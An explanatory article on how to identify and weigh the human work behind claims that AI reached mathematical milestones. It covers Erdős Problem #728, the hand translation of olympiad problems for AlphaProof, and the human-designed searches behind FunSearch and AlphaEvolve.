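# How to find and weigh the human work behind claims that AI reached a milestone

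## The stages at which people contribute to an AI result

A milestone claim is a public statement that an AI system has achieved something people treat as a sign of progress, such as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (the leading contest for high-school students), a better algorithm, or a proof of a decades-old conjecture. The achievements have grown quickly. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) reports that the olympiad golds came in July 2025 and that, sixteen months later, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's model Claude.

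The words "working with" can describe almost any kind of human contribution. People choose problems, word them, build the software, prompt it, and sort and check its output, but a headline rarely has room for any of this. What a result shows about the machine depends on which of these jobs people did and how hard those jobs were.

### Models, agents, scaffolds and Lean

A language model is a program that takes text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. It writes whole answers, including proofs, by adding each prediction to the text and predicting again. The model produces only text on its own, so it needs other software to run a calculation, search the literature or start a fresh review of its draft, and then feed the result back to it. This software is the scaffold, which many writers, including Liu, call a harness. An agent is usually defined as a model plus its scaffold.

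Aletheia, a mathematics agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model, is a fairly simple example. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how one component drafts a solution, another looks for faults in it and a third revises it. The cycle repeats until the second component approves the solution or the attempts run out.

Lean is a programming language in which people, and now models, write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a small program, called the kernel, to check every step. Formalization means translating mathematics from ordinary language into this form. Most Lean proofs draw on Mathlib, a large library of formalized mathematics that volunteers maintain.

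### The life of one result

Erdős Problem #728 is a useful example because there is a record of who did what. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Number 728 is about factorials: if a!·b! divides n!·(a+b−n)!, how large can the gap a+b−n be? In January 2026 it became the first Erdős problem that mathematicians regarded as fully resolved by AI autonomously, meaning that people contributed nothing to the essential content after posing the problem. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) rewrote the AI's Lean proof as readable mathematics and added an appendix on how the problem was solved.

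First, someone has to choose the problem. Erdős posed this one, Bloom listed it, and Kevin Barreto, who operated the AI systems, decided to try it. The choice matters because "open" problems differ enormously in difficulty. On Bloom's site, "open" means little more than that a professional mathematician once searched the internet for a solution and found none. People almost always make this choice. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, classified 24 AI-assisted results in information theory, and people had formulated the question in every one. It helps to ask who picked the problem and why they thought it could be solved.

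People also had to work out the precise statement of the problem. On 4 January Barreto announced a proof, but the wording on the site was vague and he had settled only one reading of it. Without restrictions on a and b, the question has easy answers, since very large values of a and b make the gap huge. Participants in the site's forum agreed that his result was partial and identified the version that should count. The final theorem keeps a and b between εn and (1−ε)n, for any ε between 0 and ½, and shows that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ there are infinitely many triples with a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. In other cases, people have translated the problem into Lean by hand before the machine started, as they did for AlphaProof, DeepMind's olympiad system. A reader should therefore want to see the exact statement the machine received and to know whether anyone changed it between attempts.

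People also contribute by building the system. Barreto combined two products. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an informal argument, and Harmonic's Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. In other projects, people also write an evaluator, a program that scores each candidate solution during an automated search. The builders may never look at the theorem, but their work can determine whether the AI proves it. Liu reports that GPT-5.5 Pro, in its ordinary web interface, gave a wrong proof for a problem about algebraic groups, while GPT-5.5 in a generate-and-check scaffold named Rethlas produced a correct one in 44 minutes from the statement alone. Liu works on this family of agents and selected the comparisons, so they show that a scaffold can make the difference, but not how often it does. It helps to find out whether the builders made the system for mathematics in general or for the particular result.

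Steering is human input during a run, which is one attempt from the first instruction to the final output. #728 needed very little of it. On 5 January Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version the forum had settled on. The model answered that it could, and Aristotle produced a formal proof the next day. Ernest Ryu did far more steering. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* recounts how Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old question about an optimization method. The model kept producing wrong proofs with useful steps in them. Ryu checked each one and put the sound parts into the next prompt. About twelve hours of this over three days gave him only a simplified case, and the full proof took a few more days. Both results could be reported as AI solving an open problem, but the prompts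 would show how much steering each took, so they are worth asking for.

At the selection stage, people choose which problems to try, which outputs to keep and which results to announce. In December 2025 a DeepMind team ran Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems then marked open, and Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) reported the full count in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. Aletheia's own checker passed 212 answers, and people reached a definite grade on 200 of them. Of those, 137 were wrong and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant. Five of the 13 seemed to be new. Readers need the 700 to turn those five successes into a success rate. Sothanaphan's account of #728 does not record how many other problems Barreto had tried, so readers cannot work out a rate from it.

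### Correctness, novelty and the write-up

Lean checked the proof for #728. If Lean's kernel accepts a proof that uses only Lean's standard axioms, that is strong evidence that the formal statement follows from those axioms and the definitions in the file, however unreliable the author was. Lean's editor shows a blue double check mark next to a proved theorem, but the mark appears even if an earlier lemma contains "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof. Only a command that lists the axioms reveals this. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones and recommends a stricter check for both. In that check, a tool named comparator matches the submitted theorem against a statement that someone trustworthy wrote separately, and can recheck the proof with several independent kernels.

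None of this establishes whether the formal statement means what people think it means. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who believe they have proved something, gives the example of a complicated formula that its author names "TheRiemannHypothesis" but that is not the Riemann hypothesis. Lean will still accept a valid proof of that formula. Mathlib's maintainers have vetted its statements of some famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis. For anything else, a Lean expert has to compare the formal statement with the claim. Of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers, 50 solved a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend, and Lean's kernel would also have accepted a formal proof of the same misreading. So one should ask who checked the argument and, separately, who checked that it proves the advertised result.

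A Lean check also cannot show that a result is new. For #728, a forum participant who goes by KoishiChan did the novelty check, searching earlier work for an existing solution, and found none. KoishiChan had previously found earlier solutions to several problems that AI had supposedly solved, so the failure to find one here is some evidence of novelty, though no search can rule one out. The DeepMind team found this step the longest and hardest part of their project, and their count of new autonomous solutions fell from nine to five as they went. The October 2025 dispute over ten "open" Erdős problems was also about novelty, because the solutions GPT-5 had found were already in print. A claim of novelty is about as reliable as the search behind it, so it helps to know who searched and for how long.

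The last stage is the write-up. Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on its own proof to simplify it. Sothanaphan then worked with ChatGPT to extract a version people could read. ChatGPT wrote much of the wording, and Sothanaphan checked all of it and rewrote parts. Tian and Narayanan point out that reconstructing a machine's argument may also expose a missing condition, or a mismatch between a program and the theorem it is supposed to establish. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, proposes that authors should not publish a result if they could not give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

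The proof of #728 was autonomous in the usual sense, since nobody who took part appears to have supplied an idea for it. But that sense assumes that someone had already posed the problem, and people finished posing this one only after the AI had answered a different version of it.

### Help for one result and help for everyone

The proof of #728 also rests on older human work. Its strategy resembles arguments by Erdős and the number theorist Carl Pomerance. One key step uses Kummer's theorem, under which the exponent of a prime p in the factorization of the middle binomial coefficient (2m choose m) equals the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p. The Lean proof imports this theorem from Mathlib.

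Training data, published mathematics and software libraries are general inputs. A human solver would also have read Pomerance and cited Kummer, and people would still have considered the solution the solver's own. Barreto's request of 5 January and the forum's clarification are run-specific contributions, meaning human work done for this particular result, and it is these that bear on a milestone claim. Tian and Narayanan similarly argue that earlier work matters to an account of AI involvement when it clarifies the task, the guidance or the steps needed to use the output, while tracing who originated every preceding idea is a job common to all scholarship.

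General input is hard to distinguish from problem-specific help when it contains the answer. Aletheia found a correct solution to Erdős Problem #397, but the problem turned out to be nearly identical to one from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without attribution. If that happens, the training data has served as a very large hint, even though it is a general input. Similarly, a scaffold that already existed and serves many problems looks like a general input, but a search that engineers designed around a single target does not.

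### Undisclosed help and help lost in the headline

Sometimes the public record does not show what people contributed. In May 2026 Gu and Sellke disproved the Gaussian completely monotone conjecture, a ten-year-old question about entropy, with a counterexample that GPT-5.5 Pro reportedly found. Tian and Narayanan could not establish whether the model produced it after one prompt or after a long exchange. They had the same difficulty with 11 of their 24 results. This need not mean that anyone concealed anything, since many authors write only a sentence or two about AI use. Occasionally the gap leads to a dispute. Liu records that when OpenAI announced results on ten open problems in August 2026, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas came from their own unpublished work. All the results had Lean certificates, which can verify a proof but not the origin of its ideas.

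Sothanaphan's abstract describes Problem #728 as "fully resolved autonomously by an AI system", but the appendix names the people who ran the systems, fixed the statement, searched the literature and simplified the proof. People repeat the abstract's claim without these details. Feng and colleagues blame an "evaluation gap", in which only a few experts can judge most research results, so misinformation about AI mathematics spreads unchecked in the popular press.

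In most well-documented cases, the human help is on record but missing from the headline, so readers can often audit the claim themselves from the methods section, acknowledgments and appendices. This pattern is partly a selection effect, since undisclosed help leaves little to document.

### Why forecasters should care

People who forecast AI progress use milestones as data points, so they need to know what each one measures. If an expert chose a problem that was ready to be solved, translated it and corrected the model for a week, the result measures the expert and the model together. A forecast that ignored the expert's part would overestimate what AI will do unaided, or how much research one could get by buying more computers. Tao complains that most public evidence suffers from reporting bias, and that reports often omit the number of attempts, the human scaffolding, the computing cost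 and the overlap with earlier literature.

Readers can just as easily make the opposite mistake of giving an AI too little credit because people helped. Liu describes a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, in number theory, for which GPT-6 Astra needed many rounds of human guidance in its web interface. The same model inside Rethlas, with a separate checking agent, produced a proof without guidance. Anyone who dismissed the first proof because of the human help would have misjudged how soon software could replace that help. So the discount, which is how much human help lowers what a claim shows about the AI, depends on the kind of help and how easily a program could supply it.

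The second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on research problems whose solutions have never appeared online, provides cleaner evidence. Four systems attempted ten problems under controlled conditions, and experts refereed the answers. Tao reports that seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The organizers fixed the number of problems in advance, while most announcements lack such a total.

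### The audit questions

For any other claim, a reader has to reconstruct the division of labor by asking:

- Who put the problem into the exact form the machine received?
- Who designed the system or the search, and how much of it did they build for this result?
- What did people tell the model during the run, and did any of it contain an idea the result needs?
- How many problems and attempts lie behind the reported success, and who decided what to announce?
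- Who checked that the result is right, and who checked that it matches the headline?
- Who looked for earlier solutions, and how thoroughly?
- Would the machine have done as well without the human?
- Is there a record of who did what, and can outsiders see it?
- Given the answers, how large should the discount be?

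## Who put the problem into a form the machine could use

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems in ordinary language. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems could not process the problems in that form, so people had to rewrite them first. A year later, the leading systems worked from ordinary language. Comparing the two years gives some idea of how much the rewriting contributed to the 2024 results.

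### A special language for geometry

DeepMind presented AlphaGeometry in January 2024. It combines a language model with a deduction engine, a program that applies the rules of geometry to a figure to work out facts such as which angles are equal or which lines are perpendicular. When a proof needs a point or line that the problem does not mention, the language model proposes one. To train the language model, according to Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year’s Math Olympiad* (2024), the researchers generated a large number of starting figures, ran the engine on them, and turned the results into theorems with matching proofs.

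The engine cannot process ordinary sentences, so someone has to restate each problem in a small language with a fixed set of relations. For example, "A, B, C and D lie on one circle" becomes something like `cyclic a b c d`. AlphaGeometry 2, the version DeepMind used at the 2024 olympiad, still needed problems restated in its own language. It had a much faster engine and more training data than the first version, and it could handle problems about moving objects and about equations between angles, ratios or distances. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), it could solve 83% of the olympiad's geometry problems from the previous 25 years, against 53% for the first version.

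### How AlphaProof finds a proof

DeepMind built AlphaProof, which works in Lean, for algebra, number theory and combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arrangements). *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, described the method in *Nature* in November 2025, sixteen months after the announcement.

A Lean proof usually consists of tactics, short commands that each change what is left to prove. At every step, AlphaProof's neural network takes the current goals as input, proposes several tactics and estimates how much of the proof remains. A search program tries the tactics in Lean, discards those that fail and works mostly on the promising branches. If a tactic splits the goal into parts, the system has to prove all of them, and the search concentrates on the part that looks hardest. The search stops when it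 has a complete proof or disproof, or when it reaches its computing limit.

AlphaProof's network first learned to predict code and mathematical text, and then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. The main phase of training was reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and adjusts towards what works. This required far more Lean problems than people had ever written, so the team trained a version of Gemini to translate problems into Lean. It turned about one million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and learned from every success.

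Many of these translations were wrong. This did little harm in training, because AlphaProof could practise just as well on a mistranslated problem, but in a contest a proof of the wrong statement earns no points.

AlphaProof also trains while it attempts the hardest problems. Gemini writes variants of the target problem, such as special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps, and the system ends up with hundreds of thousands of them. AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original together. On a set of past olympiad problems that excluded geometry, it solved 43.7% with a long search alone and 58.3% with the largest amount of this extra training.

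Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand to get the automatic translator started, and the team added about a hundred elementary theorems to the library. Both contributions were general, since they served every problem, and the team stopped the main training and fixed the settings before the olympiad released its 2024 problems. Software wrote the variants of each contest problem. Translating the contest problems is therefore the main human contribution on record that was specific to this run.

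### The 2024 result

AlphaProof proved Problems 1, 2 and 6, and AlphaGeometry 2 proved Problem 4. Neither system solved Problem 3 or Problem 5, both in combinatorics. Each problem is worth seven points, so their combined score was 28 out of 42, one point below the gold threshold. Only five of the 609 contestants solved Problem 6.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, judged the four solutions and gave them all full marks. AlphaGeometry 2 took 19 seconds once it had the translated problem, while AlphaProof took two to three days for each of its three. Scientific American reported that Gowers thought the students would undoubtedly have scored higher with that much time. The computing time weakens the comparison with a silver medallist, though it isn't human help.

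DeepMind's announcement did disclose the translation, in a single sentence well below a headline about a silver-medal standard.

### One problem in English and in Lean

Problem 1 is a good example because it is short. Contestants had to find every real number α for which the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n. Here ⌊x⌋ means the greatest integer no larger than x.

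On the Lean community's chat server, the mathematician Floris van Doorn guessed what AlphaProof had received. Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, confirmed the guess on behalf of the team:

```
theorem imo_2024_p1 :
    {(α : ℝ) | ∀ (n : ℕ), 0 < n → (n : ℤ) ∣ (∑ i in Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋)}
    = _ := by
  sorry
```

The wording of the official paper from the IMO (2024) matches it piece by piece:

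| Olympiad paper | Lean statement |
|---|---|
| "Determine" | `= _` |
| "all real numbers α" | `(α : ℝ)` |
| "for every positive integer n" | `∀ (n : ℕ), 0 < n →` |
| ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ | `∑ i in Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋` |
| "is a multiple of n" | `(n : ℤ) ∣` |

The underscore is a blank for the answer, as "sorry" is for the proof.

Even here the translator had decisions to make. Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, so "positive" needs the separate condition `0 < n`. Leaving it out would do no harm in this problem, because for n = 0 the sum is empty and Lean counts 0 as a multiple of 0. In other problems, a slip like this can change the question. Lean evaluates division by zero as 0, and 3 − 5 as 0 when the numbers are natural numbers. Myers calls these "junk values" in *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, and a translator has to make sure they don't change the meaning of the problem.

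Other choices don't change the mathematics but affect how easy the problem is to work on. Problem 2 asks for all pairs of positive integers with a certain property. In *Imo2024P2*, Myers used ℕ+, a type that contains only the positive integers. His conventions recommend ℕ with a separate condition that the numbers are positive, because Mathlib has more ready-made lemmas for ℕ. Google's *The formal-imo benchmark* (2025) describes similar choices, such as whether to represent twelve users in a problem by the numbers 0 to 11, which is shorter but less like the English.

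DeepMind's translators also wrote each problem as one self-contained theorem, turning any definitions into assumptions of that theorem. Myers considers this artificial and thinks an AI solver should handle separate definitions, as it would have to in practical use. So the translators were, to some extent, adapting the problems to the machine.

### Who supplied the answer

Finding the answer is often a large part of solving a "determine all" problem. When DeepMind published its proofs, some readers noticed that the theorem for Problem 6 contained the answer, 2, and concluded that the translators had supplied it. If they had, the silver-medal claim would have been much weaker.

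The published files show the theorem after the system had filled in the answer. Heather Macbeth, another Lean user, asked in Wieser's thread whether the team had used the "easy mode", in which the statement includes the answer. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that they had used the hard mode, and that otherwise he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds".

Hubert and colleagues later explained that the team asked the public Gemini 1.5 Pro model for 500 candidate answers to each problem that needed one, with hand-written examples in the prompt. AlphaProof then tried to refute the candidates. In Problem 1, for example, the guess that α can be any integer fails for α = 1 and n = 2, since 1 + 2 = 3 is not a multiple of 2. If α is an even integer 2k, the sum is k·n(n+1), which is always a multiple of n. The correct answer is the even integers, and most of the work is proving that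 no other number qualifies.

Within ten minutes per candidate answer, AlphaProof refuted 99% of the wrong answers for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6, probably because Problem 6 asks for the smallest value of a bound. Refuting the answer 3 requires showing that 2 is enough, which is much of the original problem. The guesses for Problem 5 also included the right answer, but AlphaProof never proved it.

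So the system supplied the answers. Leaving a blank gives a person the small job of checking what fills it, because a solver could copy the description of the set from the left-hand side into the blank and "prove" that the set equals itself. Lean would accept this, and Myers knows of no general automatic test for a genuine answer.

### Was the translation clerical?

Hubert and colleagues treat translating the problems into formal statements as a side issue. They had consulted the judges, who cared mainly about whether the system could solve them in that form. They also compare the translation to the olympiad's practice of giving contestants the problems in their native language.

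The best evidence for this view comes from an experiment the team ran alongside the contest. The team's automatic translator produced correct Lean statements for Problems 1, 2 and 6, the same three problems AlphaProof solved. In hindsight, software could have done the human translators' job for every point AlphaProof earned.

It would not be quite right to conclude that the experts were unnecessary on the day, however.

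Someone still had to make sure the statements were correct. With one attempt per problem, the automatic translator correctly translated 60% of 50 representative olympiad problems. Its success rate was 81% in algebra, 77% in number theory and 33% in combinatorics. If those rates applied independently to two algebra problems and one in number theory, all three translations would be correct about half the time. Without the experts, DeepMind would have risked using days of computing on a mistranslated problem.

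Translating Problem 5 is harder to describe as clerical work. A snail has to cross a board of 2024 rows and 2023 columns that hides 2022 monsters, and returns to the start whenever it meets one. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing. A student understands this at once, but in Lean the translator has to define the board, the possible positions of the monsters, a path, and a strategy that takes account of what earlier attempts revealed. DeepMind's experts tried to do this within the first day and failed.

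Myers, who wrote his own version, warned in Wieser's thread that it would be easy to get this statement wrong without also formalizing a solution. He finished formalizing one in November 2024, four months after the contest, and found no mistakes in his statement. His solution was longer than any olympiad solution then in Mathlib's archive. If AlphaProof had solved Problem 5, the people who worked out how to state it would have deserved some of the credit.

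Mathlib lacked so much of the relevant material, including incircles and congruence, that many olympiad geometry problems were impractical even to state in Lean, so the team sent Problem 4 to AlphaGeometry 2. But that system's language could not express inequalities or a variable number of points, and Myers pointed to past olympiad problems that its developers had not attempted, some of which mix geometry with combinatorics. In such cases, the machine can try only the problems that its human-designed language can express.

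A translator can also make a problem easier without giving away the answer. Myers mentions benchmark problems that ask for only one direction of an "if and only if" statement, which may leave out half the work. (Formal statements can also simply be wrong, as Hubert and colleagues found in two public benchmarks.)

The hand translation probably added little to the 2024 score. But the score shows only that the systems could solve some very hard problems once someone had stated them formally, not that they could have worked from the printed exam.

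### Ordinary language in 2025

DeepMind had already tried a Gemini-based system that needed no translation on the 2024 problems, though it reported only that the results "showed great promise". In July 2025, both Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level. Their models took the problems in ordinary language and wrote ordinary proofs within the contest's time limit, so they needed neither the translators nor the three-day runs of the year before. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

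They had not gone everywhere. The mathematician Emily Riehl, writing in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, points out that some entrants still submitted Lean proofs in 2025. The start-up Harmonic posted proofs of five problems and ByteDance solved four, but people had to adapt the questions to these models, which then took days. Publicly available models did badly in a parallel test by MathArena, where five of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, failed to produce a single completely correct solution. (Outside researchers soon got far more out of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a scaffold that checked its drafts.)

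The olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's gold-level answers, while OpenAI recruited a panel of former medallists to grade its own. Official grading is better evidence that the proofs deserved their marks, because the company did not choose the markers.

An olympiad mark is not much better evidence about human help than a Lean certificate, since neither shows where the ideas came from. Gregor Dolinar, the olympiad's president, said that the organization "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing, any human involvement and whether the results could be reproduced. Riehl raises a related concern about models that generate several solutions and submit the one they grade highest. She compares this to a group of students who work separately and hand in only their best answer. The choice is part of the system's performance if the model makes it, but it is human selection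 if an employee does.

The 2024 result involved more human work than those of 2025, but in one respect it is easier to audit. The translation produced a formal statement that outsiders could read and argue about, whereas they can't see a hint typed into a prompt unless the company publishes the prompt.

### Perfect scores in 2026

At the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, the Chinese social media company RedNote (Xiaohongshu) scored 42 out of 42 with its model dots-note-3.0. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* reports perfect scores for two Chinese companies, RedNote and Huawei. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026).

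The conditions were stricter than any on record for 2024. Companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit their answers by a deadline. RedNote said that the rules prohibited human intervention during the test and that the olympiad's organizers graded its solutions. By RedNote's account, people wrote the problems, gave them to the model, submitted its answers and graded them, but did not intervene while it worked. Dolinar's point about 2025 also applies here, because grading the answers cannot confirm that nobody intervened.

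Repeating the test would be more convincing. RedNote told users it would release dots-note-3.0 openly, though Chen notes that it promised this for "the near future" without giving details. If it does, anyone with enough computing power could give the model the same six problems and see what it does without help.

Deedy Das, an outsider to the companies and a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, has already tried this with other models. He gave the 2026 problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42. His test has its own weaknesses, since the problems were public by then and InternetUA does not mention who marked the answers. But he did not need a team of Lean experts, or the developers' help, to put the problems into a form the models could use.

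## Who designed the search in algorithm discovery

In algorithm discovery, people state the problem, write the evaluator, and usually write a first attempt for the machine to improve. The claim "AI discovered an algorithm" can describe either a search that engineers built around a single target or a general system that started from a short description.

### The discovery loop

The method suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding the largest network with some property may be very hard, but a short program can confirm that a given network has the property and count its links.

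Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, give pseudocode for the automated part of one such system. With the human steps added, the whole process looks roughly like this:

```
problem  = choose a problem with scorable answers      # human
evaluate = write the evaluator                         # human
start    = write a starting program                    # human
advice   = write the prompt                            # human

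repeat until satisfied:                                # human decides
    database = [start]                                 # machine
    repeat thousands of times:                         # machine
        parents = pick high-scoring programs           # machine
        child   = model rewrites parents, using advice # machine
        score   = evaluate(child)                      # machine runs human code
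        keep child if it works and scores well         # machine
    read the best programs and their output            # human
    revise evaluate, start or advice                   # human

compare the result with earlier work and announce it   # human
```

The scoring line is easy to misread. A machine executes it thousands of times without supervision, but a person decided what it rewards.

In a diagram in their paper, Novikov and colleagues write that the human defines "What?" and the system figures out "How?". The division is less clear in practice, because a starting program or prompt can contain much of the "how".

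### AlphaTensor and the matrix game

Much of this work concerns matrix multiplication, which computers do constantly. The schoolbook method uses eight multiplications of numbers to multiply two 2×2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so applying it twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

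Every method of this kind corresponds to a way of writing a certain three-dimensional array of numbers, called a tensor, as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece requires one multiplication, so a sum with fewer pieces gives a faster algorithm.

In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor searched for such sums by playing a game. Its developers had designed the game for this purpose, and it was useful only for this one family of problems. The tensor is the board, each move subtracts one piece, and the player tries to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor learned to play by reinforcement learning. It reduced the 4×4 case to 47 multiplications, but only in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0.

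### FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch replaced the special-purpose game with a language model that writes code. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. A cap set is a collection of length-n lists of 0s, 1s and 2s in which no three different lists add up to zero modulo 3 in every position. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given n. For n = 4 there are 81 possible lists, which match the 81 cards of the game Set, and the largest cap set has 20.

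The researchers did not ask the model for a cap set, or even for a complete program. They wrote a skeleton that builds one greedily, which looks like this in simplified form:

```
def build_cap_set(n):
    chosen = []
    for v in all_vectors(n), highest priority(v) first:
        if v completes no line with two vectors in chosen:
            chosen.append(v)
    return chosen
```

The model could change only `priority`, a function that gives each vector a number. The starting version gave every vector the same number. People had fixed everything else, including the order of construction, the test for lines and the score, which was the size of the finished set.

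The skeleton excludes no largest cap set, because a priority function that ranks the members of such a set above everything else will make the greedy procedure build it. The skeleton supplied the routine code, where the model might have made mistakes, and left the model to write the hard part, the priority function. It also left few opportunities for cheating, since the human-written test rejects any vector that would break the rules.

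For n = 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors, where the previous best had 496. Only four of 140 runs reached 512. The result improved a lower bound, and the largest size for n = 8 was still unknown in October 2026, though some press coverage reported that the system had solved a famous open problem.

The researchers also used FunSearch to study how fast cap sets can grow as n increases. The growth rate, called the capacity, is at most 2.756, and the best lower bound was 2.2180. To raise the lower bound, they searched for "admissible sets", which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. The first search raised it to 2.2184.

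The researchers then read the winning function's code and saw that it treated its twelve coordinates in four groups of three: {0, 4, 8}, {1, 5, 9}, {2, 6, 10} and {3, 7, 11}. They checked the set it produced and found that rotating the entries within any group left the set unchanged, a symmetry nobody had asked for. They restricted FunSearch to sets with this kind of symmetry, which shrank the search space enough for it to handle far larger cases.

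| Search | Lower bound on the capacity |
|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 2.2180 |
| FunSearch, no symmetry required | 2.2184 |
| FunSearch, symmetric sets with 15 coordinates | 2.2195 |
| FunSearch, symmetric sets with 24 coordinates | 2.2202 |

About four-fifths of the total improvement came after people narrowed the search. They do not deserve all the credit for that improvement, because the symmetry was in the machine's program before anyone noticed it. But FunSearch had no step for detecting a pattern in its own output and redesigning the search around it. Google DeepMind (2023) presented the episode as collaboration, which seems right.

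The language model's contribution is harder to estimate. Romera-Paredes told Scientific American that the team used it as "a creativity engine". The paper describes it more modestly, as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas" that probably uses little context about the problem. The results did not depend much on which model the team chose, which suggests that the evaluator, the skeleton and about a million samples accounted for much of the success.

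### How AlphaEvolve reached 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on the same principle as FunSearch with fewer restrictions. FunSearch rewrote one function of up to about 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files with hundreds of lines. It needs thousands of samples rather than millions, and unlike FunSearch it gets better results from better models.

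AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for such methods, and that program found this one.

Novikov and colleagues supplied the starting program, a standard optimizer that begins with random pieces and gradually adjusts them until their sum is close to the tensor. The evaluator ran each new version of the optimizer from many random starting points on a chosen set of matrix sizes. It rewarded versions for reaching a small number of pieces and for doing so often. It also rounded every entry to the nearest whole or half number, so that a success would be an exact method rather than an approximation. The prompt included a request for solutions close to such numbers. The published list of changes shows that the starting program already worked with complex numbers, so a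 person probably made that choice too.

AlphaEvolve then made 15 successive changes, including adding random noise to help the optimizer out of dead ends and a penalty that pulled the entries towards whole and half numbers. The idea behind the penalty came from the prompt, but AlphaEvolve worked out how to implement it and the schedule for strengthening it. The researchers say that adding their own ideas to the starting program improved the results for some other matrix sizes, but that the 48-multiplication result came from the simple version.

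People supplied the mathematical formulation, a conventional optimizer and a careful evaluator, but none of these contained a method for getting below 49. Much less of the human work was specific to matrices than in AlphaTensor.

### The record before and after AlphaEvolve

DeepMind called the result the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm "in this setting" after 56 years. The qualification is important because Abraham Waksman needed only 46 multiplications in 1970, as a post on the MaplePrimes forum, *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, points out. Waksman's method assumes that a × b equals b × a, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so it can't be applied repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix, as Strassen's can. Novikov and colleagues exclude such methods for that reason in a footnote to their paper.

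A more serious challenge to the word "first" comes from Igor Kaporin's 2024 paper, *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations*. The Brent equations are the conditions a matrix multiplication method must satisfy. Kaporin rewrote them with several times fewer unknowns, solved them numerically, and reported a 48-multiplication method for the 4×4 case. He also reported a 32-multiplication method for multiplying a 2×4 matrix by a 4×5 matrix. For that case, Novikov and colleagues give 33 as the previous best and 32 as AlphaEvolve's result.

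Kaporin's 4×4 solution uses complex numbers, and a supporting document listed in *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* describes it as exact "up to the floating point tolerance". The numbers satisfy the equations to within the computer's rounding error, while AlphaEvolve's rounding gives an exact solution. This difference may be why Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* still credits AlphaEvolve with the first such method. Even so, a specialist with a well-designed conventional search had reached the same number of multiplications at least several months earlier. AlphaEvolve's result is therefore good evidence that a general system can match specialists, but weaker evidence that it can surpass them.

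People soon improved on the machine's answer. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, asked whether a change of coordinates could turn AlphaEvolve's method into one without complex numbers. They found such a change, and the new version uses only fractions. (They also mention in a footnote that someone had announced a similar 48 before AlphaEvolve, presumably Kaporin.)

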